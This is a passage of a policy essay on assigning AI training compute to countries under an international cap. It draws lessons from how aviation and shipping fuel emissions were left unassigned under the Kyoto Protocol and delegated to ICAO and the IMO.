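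Countries would also need a common unit. Chips can work with shorter numbers, so that each operation uses fewer resources, and one government might count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues would convert everything to 16-bit operations or count the operations performed, whichever gives the higher figure. A developer then couldn't lower its total by switching to shorter numbers.

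### National budgets do need a split

Governments might instead agree on a compute budget for each country and year. A budget would limit a country's total training compute, which a per-run cap does not. Under a cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a country could still carry out any number of runs of 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But a country could use its whole budget on a single run, so an agreement meant to limit both total compute and the size of each run would need both a budget and a cap.

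Compute budgets resemble emission targets much more than per-run caps do, so each FLOP should count once. If C counted the invented run in full and A and B also counted the compute used on their territory, a run of 6.0 units would use up 10.8 units of budget. If only the hosts counted it, 1.2 units would go uncounted. The half-and-half rule is more useful here than for a per-run cap, although it still leaves 0.6 units uncounted.

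In a chart of training compute by country, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, Poleg already divides each multinational model equally among the countries associated with it. A joint French and American model would count half for each country, even if one partner did most of the work. Governments sharing out budgets would probably want to weight the shares.

Giving each host country a compute budget would create the same problem as at the Dutch ports. If OpenAI trained a model in Narvik, the run would count against Norway's budget, and the Norwegian government might have to choose between foreign customers and its own developers.

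Renting chips is more like trading electricity than selling bunker fuel, and the UNFCCC secretariat considered electricity trade in the same 1996 paper. Denmark, which generated nearly all its electricity from fossil and other fuels, sold 1.3 terawatt hours to Sweden in 1993. Either Denmark could count the emissions from generating that electricity, or Sweden could count them using information from Denmark. The secretariat saw no obvious way for an importing country to estimate the emissions by itself.

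A developer's government is in a better position than Sweden was, because the developer has its own logs of the run. The government needs the host's figures only to check whether the developer is telling the truth. Outsiders can't replace those logs with estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that range covers research and answering users' questions as well as training. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training combined, so if budgets were based on chip totals, a great deal besides training runs would count against its home country's budget.

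### The case for the host country

The host government can send inspectors into the data centre, seize the chips or have the electricity cut off, even if the developer lies about the run or nobody knows who the developer is. If the chips are abroad, the developer's government can only give orders to the company. Richardson and colleagues point out that control over a data centre depends on the power to enforce a legal claim and on whether the company cooperates, as well as on the claim itself.

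Koopmanschap and Barten think physical control is reliable even if other checks fail. If all AI chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. They see cutting the power as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing.

Scher and colleagues also rely heavily on the host. Governments would register the location and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit and update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. For runs large enough to need approval, inspectors from the United States and China would be at the facility and have to agree in writing before training started.

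The host-country rule is weak because a government has to find the chips and know that they are part of a larger run. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Each of the twenty sites with 5,000 chips would be about half that size. Together, the sites could complete the invented run in about six months at 40% of peak speed.

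So a host government is better placed to stop its part of a run, and the developer's government is better placed to measure the whole run. An agreement could give each government the task it is better placed to do.

### The developer's country first, with hosts as a check

The table shows one way to divide responsibility under a per-run cap. This division is an inference from the problems above, not a published proposal.

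| Situation | Government that answers for the whole run |
|---|---|
| One developer, based in a member country | Developer's |
| Developer is a subsidiary | Ultimate parent company's |
| Joint venture | Every partner's |
| No identifiable developer | Every host country's |
| Developer's country is outside the agreement | Every host country's |

Before a large training run, the developer would give its government an estimate of the total compute and a list of the sites it planned to use. The government would issue a number for the run, and the developer would have to give that number to every cloud company it used. Ships have a similar identifier, an IMO number that stays the same when a ship changes flag. Host governments would collect figures for the compute recorded under each number and share them with the developer's government and one another.

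Suppose the developer in C reports only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A reports 3.0 × 10²⁶ and B reports 1.8 × 10²⁶, and their total of 4.8 × 10²⁶ reveals the breach even without data from the platform at sea. The check would fail if the developer could hide more than 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the run, in places no member government monitored. It would also fail if the developer used no run number and each host mistook its part for a separate, smaller run.

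Host figures based on rental contracts could be several times too high, as in the Marin example, so a mismatch would be a reason to inspect the logs rather than proof of a breach.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests a related arrangement, in which cloud companies could meet American oversight requirements by reporting to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. This depends on trust, and the paper warns that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained, since the information is valuable commercially and strategically. An American cloud company would be unlikely to report a customer's training plans to a rival government without strict limits on what it had to reveal.

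Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary location records. *Beyond Training* reports that several let customers restrict a model's processing to a chosen region and keep the logs there. These services are for running trained models, but a company that can document where a model runs could presumably also document where one is trained.

#### Shell companies and joint ventures

A developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with loose rules and have it sign the rental contract. An assignment rule could use the ultimate parent company's country instead of the subsidiary's, as American export controls do. In the Malaysian case, the training run would then be assigned to China wherever the subsidiary was registered.

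But a government can't always identify the parent company. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, describes the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, as a web that may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025 and is reportedly the largest such importer in Southeast Asia. A member government could refuse to host a large run until the customer proved who controlled it and who would receive the finished model.

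Joint ventures need a different rule. If three partners from three countries shared the invented run equally, each country would be charged 2.0 and none would exceed the cap. Charging each country the full 6.0 would prevent this. It would also give each government a reason to check what the others' companies are doing, though each might wait for another to act. Naming the coordinator's country as the first to act would reduce that risk.

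#### Networks without a developer

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a network run entirely by its participants could leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". No training network was yet run this way when the paper appeared in 2025, but Lidin and colleagues see Covenant-72B as a step towards making open participation the default way to train large models.

Every chip in such a network is still in some country, so the host countries would have to answer for the run. They would need to get the total from the network itself, for example from its public ledger of participants' contributions. If the total exceeded the cap, each government would disconnect the participants on its territory. Disconnecting only a few would achieve little, because the network can reorganise and accept replacements, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes.

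The danger is still distant under the cap in the example. Covenant-72B used about 0.1% of the compute that cap allows, but almost half of what Scher and colleagues would allow.

#### A developer outside the agreement

If C refuses to join, assigning the run to C has no effect. A and B could still refuse to host any part of a run whose total compute exceeds the cap. The developer would then lose 80% of its planned compute and have to replace it in C, at sea, or in another country outside the agreement.

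Few treaty proposals close this route. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for countries that haven't joined. The others focus more on monitoring chips already under control.

If C has enough chips of its own, neither the developer's country nor the host country is bound by the cap. The remaining members could cut off C's chip supply, as Scher and colleagues propose, but that would slow later runs more than the current one. They could also restrict trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The cost to C of staying outside would depend on how much it exports to the members and whether their customs officers could tell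 which goods were made using AI.

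## Should unassigned compute be handed to an international body?

An international body could usefully set a common way of measuring training compute, collect reports and add up runs that cross borders. The record of ICAO and the IMO gives little support for also letting it decide whether and when to set a limit. Both agencies eventually built good reporting systems, but neither has capped total emissions. It would be better to delegate with a limit already in force and to name the governments that must act if the body does not. These are inferences from aviation and shipping, since no government has yet delegated control of compute.

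### How long the first measures took

In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, governments gave ICAO and the IMO the task of limiting emissions from international aviation and shipping fuel. The IMO adopted its first binding measure, an efficiency standard for new ships, thirteen and a half years later, in July 2011. ICAO took about nineteen years to agree on CORSIA, its offsetting scheme for airlines, in 2016, and it adopted a CO2 standard for aircraft in 2017. Airlines will hand in their first credits under CORSIA in January 2028, thirty years after Kyoto, and ships will pay no global price on their emissions before 2030.

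Some delay is normal. The Kyoto Protocol's national targets did not start until 2008 either, but governments knew from the first day when the targets would start and how large they would be.

*Left on the High Seas* (Faber and Rensma, October 2008) gives two reasons for the deadlock. The first is that treating all ships equally conflicted with giving rich and poor countries different duties. The second is that governments negotiated parts of the same problem in separate places. SBSTA discussed which country should answer for the emissions, ICAO and the IMO discussed measures, and no forum was well suited to discussing a target. Governments were reluctant to accept responsibility for emissions when they had no agreed tools for reducing them. If an AI body only wrote technical standards while diplomats discussed the cap elsewhere, the talks could deadlock in the same way.

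### Did leaving the emissions out cause their growth?

Bunker emissions doubled between 1990 and 2024, but reporting them as a memo item, outside national totals, may not be the reason. Domestic flights and voyages offer a rough comparison because they use similar technology but count towards the national total. These British figures, in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, come from the official statistics in *Greenhouse gas emissions from transport in 2023* (2025).

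| | In the national total? | 1990 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic aviation | Yes | 1.5 | 1.2 | −22% |
| International aviation | No | 15.5 | 33.2 | +114% |
| Domestic shipping | Yes | 8.5 | 5.2 | −39% |
| International shipping | No | 8.1 | 6.3 | −23% |

The aviation figures fit the idea that leaving emissions out of national totals caused them to grow, but the shipping figures don't, because counted and uncounted shipping emissions both fell.

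Even in aviation, the accounting rule probably explains little of the gap. Domestic flights produced 0.3% of Britain's counted emissions in 2023, so cutting them would hardly have helped the government meet a target. *Number of UK domestic flights halves in the last 20 years*, by the aviation data company Cirium, attributes the decline to changing demand and to airlines dropping routes after the government doubled Air Passenger Duty, a tax on departing passengers.

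The timing doesn't fit well either. According to *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures*, emissions from international aviation fuel sold in Britain rose from 16 million tonnes in 1990 to 36 million in 2006, and were again 36 million in 2024. The fuel stayed outside the national total throughout, so exclusion can't explain why the growth stopped. In the United States, bunker emissions rose only 10% between 1990 and 2019, from 103.6 to 113.6 million tonnes, according to EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024).

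Counting emissions has not been enough to reduce them either. Grebe, Heijink and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration of Aviation Climate Targets*, a study for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, that the transport emissions counted in the EU's total rose by 17% from 1990 to 2022, while the total fell by 26%.

Demand is a better explanation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, found that emissions from flights leaving the EU and its close neighbours rose by 84% from 1990 to 2022, mostly because traffic grew faster than efficiency improved. *Global mapping of disaggregated international trade-linked transportation CO2 emissions* (Luo, Soo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the work done by ships carrying traded goods nearly tripled between 1995 and 2021. Its totals imply that those ships' emissions roughly doubled, from about 305 to 630 million tonnes, so each unit of work produced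 about 30% less CO2. The 1995 figures are rough because the researchers estimated them from the mix of ships, aircraft, lorries and trains in recent years.

Fuel is also untaxed, and clean alternatives are scarce and expensive. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, calculates in *The struggle to cut emissions from international aviation and shipping* that a price of €50 per tonne of CO2 would add about €100 to a return ticket from Berlin to New York, or 16% of the average economy fare. That increase would presumably deter some travellers. But the tax exemption is separate from the accounting rule, so a government could tax the fuel without counting it, or the reverse.

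None of these comparisons isolates the effect of exclusion. That would be difficult, because almost every country left the emissions out from the start, so there is no group that counted them to compare with the rest. Britain may provide a first test after 2033, when its carbon budget will include them.

Bruegel considers exclusion a fundamental obstacle because it weakens governments' incentive to act. This is plausible, but the Dutch study suggests the incentive is modest by itself. Grebe and colleagues concluded that writing an aviation target into the Dutch Climate Law would not ensure that the country met it, because the law contains no mechanism for cutting emissions, such as a CO2 ceiling for each airport. Adding the target would, however, make aviation part of the regular cycle in which ministers plan and review climate policy.

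Excluding aviation and shipping fuel from national totals probably did little to make people fly and ship more, but it left no government with a strong reason to cut the emissions. Leaving compute unassigned would have a similar effect. Developers would train larger models whichever country the compute counted towards, because they want better ones, but no government would be responsible for stopping a run that went too far.

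### The case for and against the agencies

ICAO has 193 member countries and the IMO nearly as many, so one rule can apply to almost all competing airlines or shipping companies. Both have technical staff, reporting systems that work and long experience of their industries. Even Transport & Environment, which concluded in 2009 that the agencies had failed on climate, said campaign groups were still pressing them to act because they were the expert bodies.

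Several proposals for AI take ICAO and the IMO as models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that both agencies monitor whether governments adopt good regulations and, in some cases, whether governments enforce them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says both combine standards, oversight, accident investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

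These qualities come from the agencies' work on safety, where the incentives differ from those for cutting emissions. An airline with frequent crashes loses passengers, and other countries can refuse to let its aircraft land, so most governments gain from following a common safety rule. An airline that cuts its CO2 pays for a benefit that the whole world shares.

A compute cap could resemble either case. Governments would want to comply for their own sake if they believed that a training run above the cap might be disastrous for the country that carried it out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that draw on nuclear governance, contrasts the lack of international consensus on AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Without that consensus, each government would mainly want the others to comply, as with emissions.

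An AI body could also face problems seen in the agencies' climate record. ICAO's founding treaty requires it to promote the growth of civil aviation, which makes it awkward for the agency to discuss reducing flights. An AI body founded to spread the benefits of AI would have a similar conflict if it also had to enforce a cap. Neither agency had a deadline, so a coalition opposed to a price on shipping emissions could prevent one just by postponing the decision.

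The resulting failure embarrasses no single government. Climate Action Tracker's *International Aviation*, an assessment by a research group that rates countries' climate policies, gives the sector the group's worst grade, "critically insufficient", and projects that emissions will more than double between 2024 and 2050 without further measures. When a country gets that grade, opposition politicians can use it against the government, but no minister is responsible for international aviation as a whole.

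Luo and colleagues add that both agencies lack enforcement authority. The agencies' own staff do lack it, but port states can detain a ship that breaks IMO rules. Enforcement in shipping works because the treaty gives particular governments the power to act.

The same would be true of compute. In the invented run with chips in two countries and at sea, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP took place on a platform that no state supervised. An international body could add this to the host countries' figures and find that the run had exceeded the cap. It would then have to ask a government to board the platform, cut its data connection or order the developer to stop. If the agreement had not said which government should act, governments could argue about that until the run was finished.

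#### Would assignment have prevented any agreement?

Defenders of the Kyoto compromise can reply that the alternative was no agreement. The United States strongly opposed assigning the emissions to countries, and SBSTA has failed to agree on a rule in three decades. If the other governments had insisted on a rule in 1997, they might have lost the binding national targets, which covered far more CO2 than bunker fuel produced.

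This is a good defence of leaving the emissions out of the first targets, but a weaker one of Article 2.2, which set no numerical target, deadline or fallback. The United States might have rejected a fallback that assigned the emissions to countries, but its officials wanted targets and timetables from the agencies, so a deadline for the agencies alone may have been possible.

### How compute differs from fuel

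Some differences would make an AI body's work easier than that of ICAO or the IMO, and others would make it harder.

| | Bunker fuel | Training compute | For an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to watch | Tens of thousands of large ships, and aircraft at thousands of airports | Relatively few sites large enough for the biggest runs | Easier |
| Suppliers | Fuel companies in most countries | A few makers of advanced chips | Easier |
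| Governments needed at the start | Most of those with large fleets, ports or airlines | Chiefly the United States, China and the chipmaking countries | Easier, if those few agree |
| Secrecy | Mostly ordinary commercial data | Commercial and military secrets | Harder |
| Existing agency | Two, both founded decades before Kyoto | None | Harder |
| Effect of a small gap | Slightly weakens a climate target | Can defeat the cap | Much harder |

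The last difference matters most. Bunker fuel produces 3.3% of the world's fossil CO2, so governments that control all other emissions have dealt with nearly all of the problem, but a cap meant to prevent a single dangerous model can fail if it misses one training run.

If an AI agency monitored 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, matching ICAO's coverage of aviation emissions, it would miss about 200,000 chips. If each performed like an H100 at 40% of peak speed, together they could do 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run at that rate would pass the invented example's cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in under four hours. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make such a run slower or impossible, but the agency would still need to know where they were before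 it could reassure anyone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, checks that declarations are both correct (the figures are right) and complete (nothing is left out). Completeness is relatively easy to check in aviation, because an airline can't fly an international route without people at the airports on both ends noticing. For compute, completeness would be harder to check than correctness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the two tasks separately, as locating AI chips and then verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run.

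Criminals sometimes split a large payment into small ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a training run between cloud companies, but points out that financial regulators can rely on banks, while a developer that owns its chips may use no intermediary. Chipmakers' sales records would be the nearest substitute.

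Creating a new body would also take time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but the treaty that strengthened its inspection role came eleven years later. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson proposed in 2025 that the United States and China immediately begin talks on an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under the UN, with a first version in place by 2028. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation, possibly within the UN or independent of it, that would develop standards and monitor compliance.

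Other researchers doubt that there will be a single body, or that one is needed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead. The problem Faber and Rensma described would then probably return, with different forums discussing the cap, the measurements and which countries are responsible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong protection of finished models preserve the American lead. But these measures would restrain only other countries' developers and leave the largest American training runs subject only to American law.

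### Conditions for a better delegation

The founding text should set the first cap and the date it takes effect. Britain and the EU together met their targets in both Kyoto periods, according to *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures*, while Article 2.2 set no target for international aviation and shipping. This comparison is only suggestive, because power stations are easier to clean up than aircraft. The cap also has to be binding, unlike the targets in the IMO's 2023 strategy.

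A cap in the founding text would also change who benefits from deadlock. The IMO had no price on emissions when its talks began, so opponents of a price got what they wanted whenever governments postponed the decision. If a compute cap were already in force, a government that wanted to loosen it would have to win over the others. But better algorithms achieve more with the same FLOP, so a fixed cap would gradually permit more capable models, and a minority could block a stricter cap. The text could therefore lower the cap each year unless members voted to stop, much as the efficiency standard is stricter for ships built later.

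Governments should also agree in advance which of them must act if the body fails. Oberthür suggested in 2003 that ICAO and the IMO could move faster if the threat of regulation under the climate convention grew stronger, or if the EU and others acted unilaterally. The EU later set deadlines and passed its own laws, and both agencies acted. Writing a default assignment into the agreement would create that pressure without depending on one government's willingness to risk a trade dispute. For compute, responsibility could default to the developer's country.

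CORSIA shows that the trigger for the default needs careful wording. The scheme costs airlines very little, yet it was enough to keep the EU from charging for long flights. If the default applied only when the body had adopted "no measure", members could avoid it by adopting a weak one. The agreement would have to define success, for example as the body having verified reports from all known sites above a certain size. Some governments would refuse to sign an agreement with such a clause, as the United States might have done in 1997. Losing a few would matter less than in shipping if the United States, China and the chipmaking countries stayed in, but losing the United States or China could make the agreement useless.

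Reporting should begin on the first day, before the body has settled every detail of measurement. Large ships did not have to report their fuel use to the IMO until 2019, more than 21 years after Kyoto, so governments spent much of that time arguing over estimates. But reporting alone does not limit emissions. Countries have published their international aviation and shipping emissions as memo items for three decades without having to reduce them. Reports are more useful when they can trigger action, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes extra scrutiny if an operator misses a scheduled report, if its computing patterns don't match the declared work, if outsiders credibly report a violation, or if a run exceeds an agreed threshold. By contrast, ICAO fills in a missing report with its own estimate, which is reasonable for an airline with a published timetable but would be dangerous for an undeclared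 data centre.

Finally, the agreement should have no open-ended military exemption, since a government could avoid counting its largest training run by moving it into a defence programme. The history of bunker fuel is only limited evidence for this condition, because military fuel was a small part of the problem. But it shows how easily an exemption can be added, even when a government raises the matter late, as the United States did before Kyoto.

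Armed forces will not want foreign inspectors to see what they are training, but they have accepted intrusive checks before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which covered tanks, artillery and aircraft and was verified in ways similar to nuclear weapons agreements. A compute agreement could let inspectors confirm the number of chips at a military site and the total FLOP of each run without seeing the data or the model. If governments still insisted on a military exemption, they could restrict it, for instance to runs below a tenth of the civilian limit.
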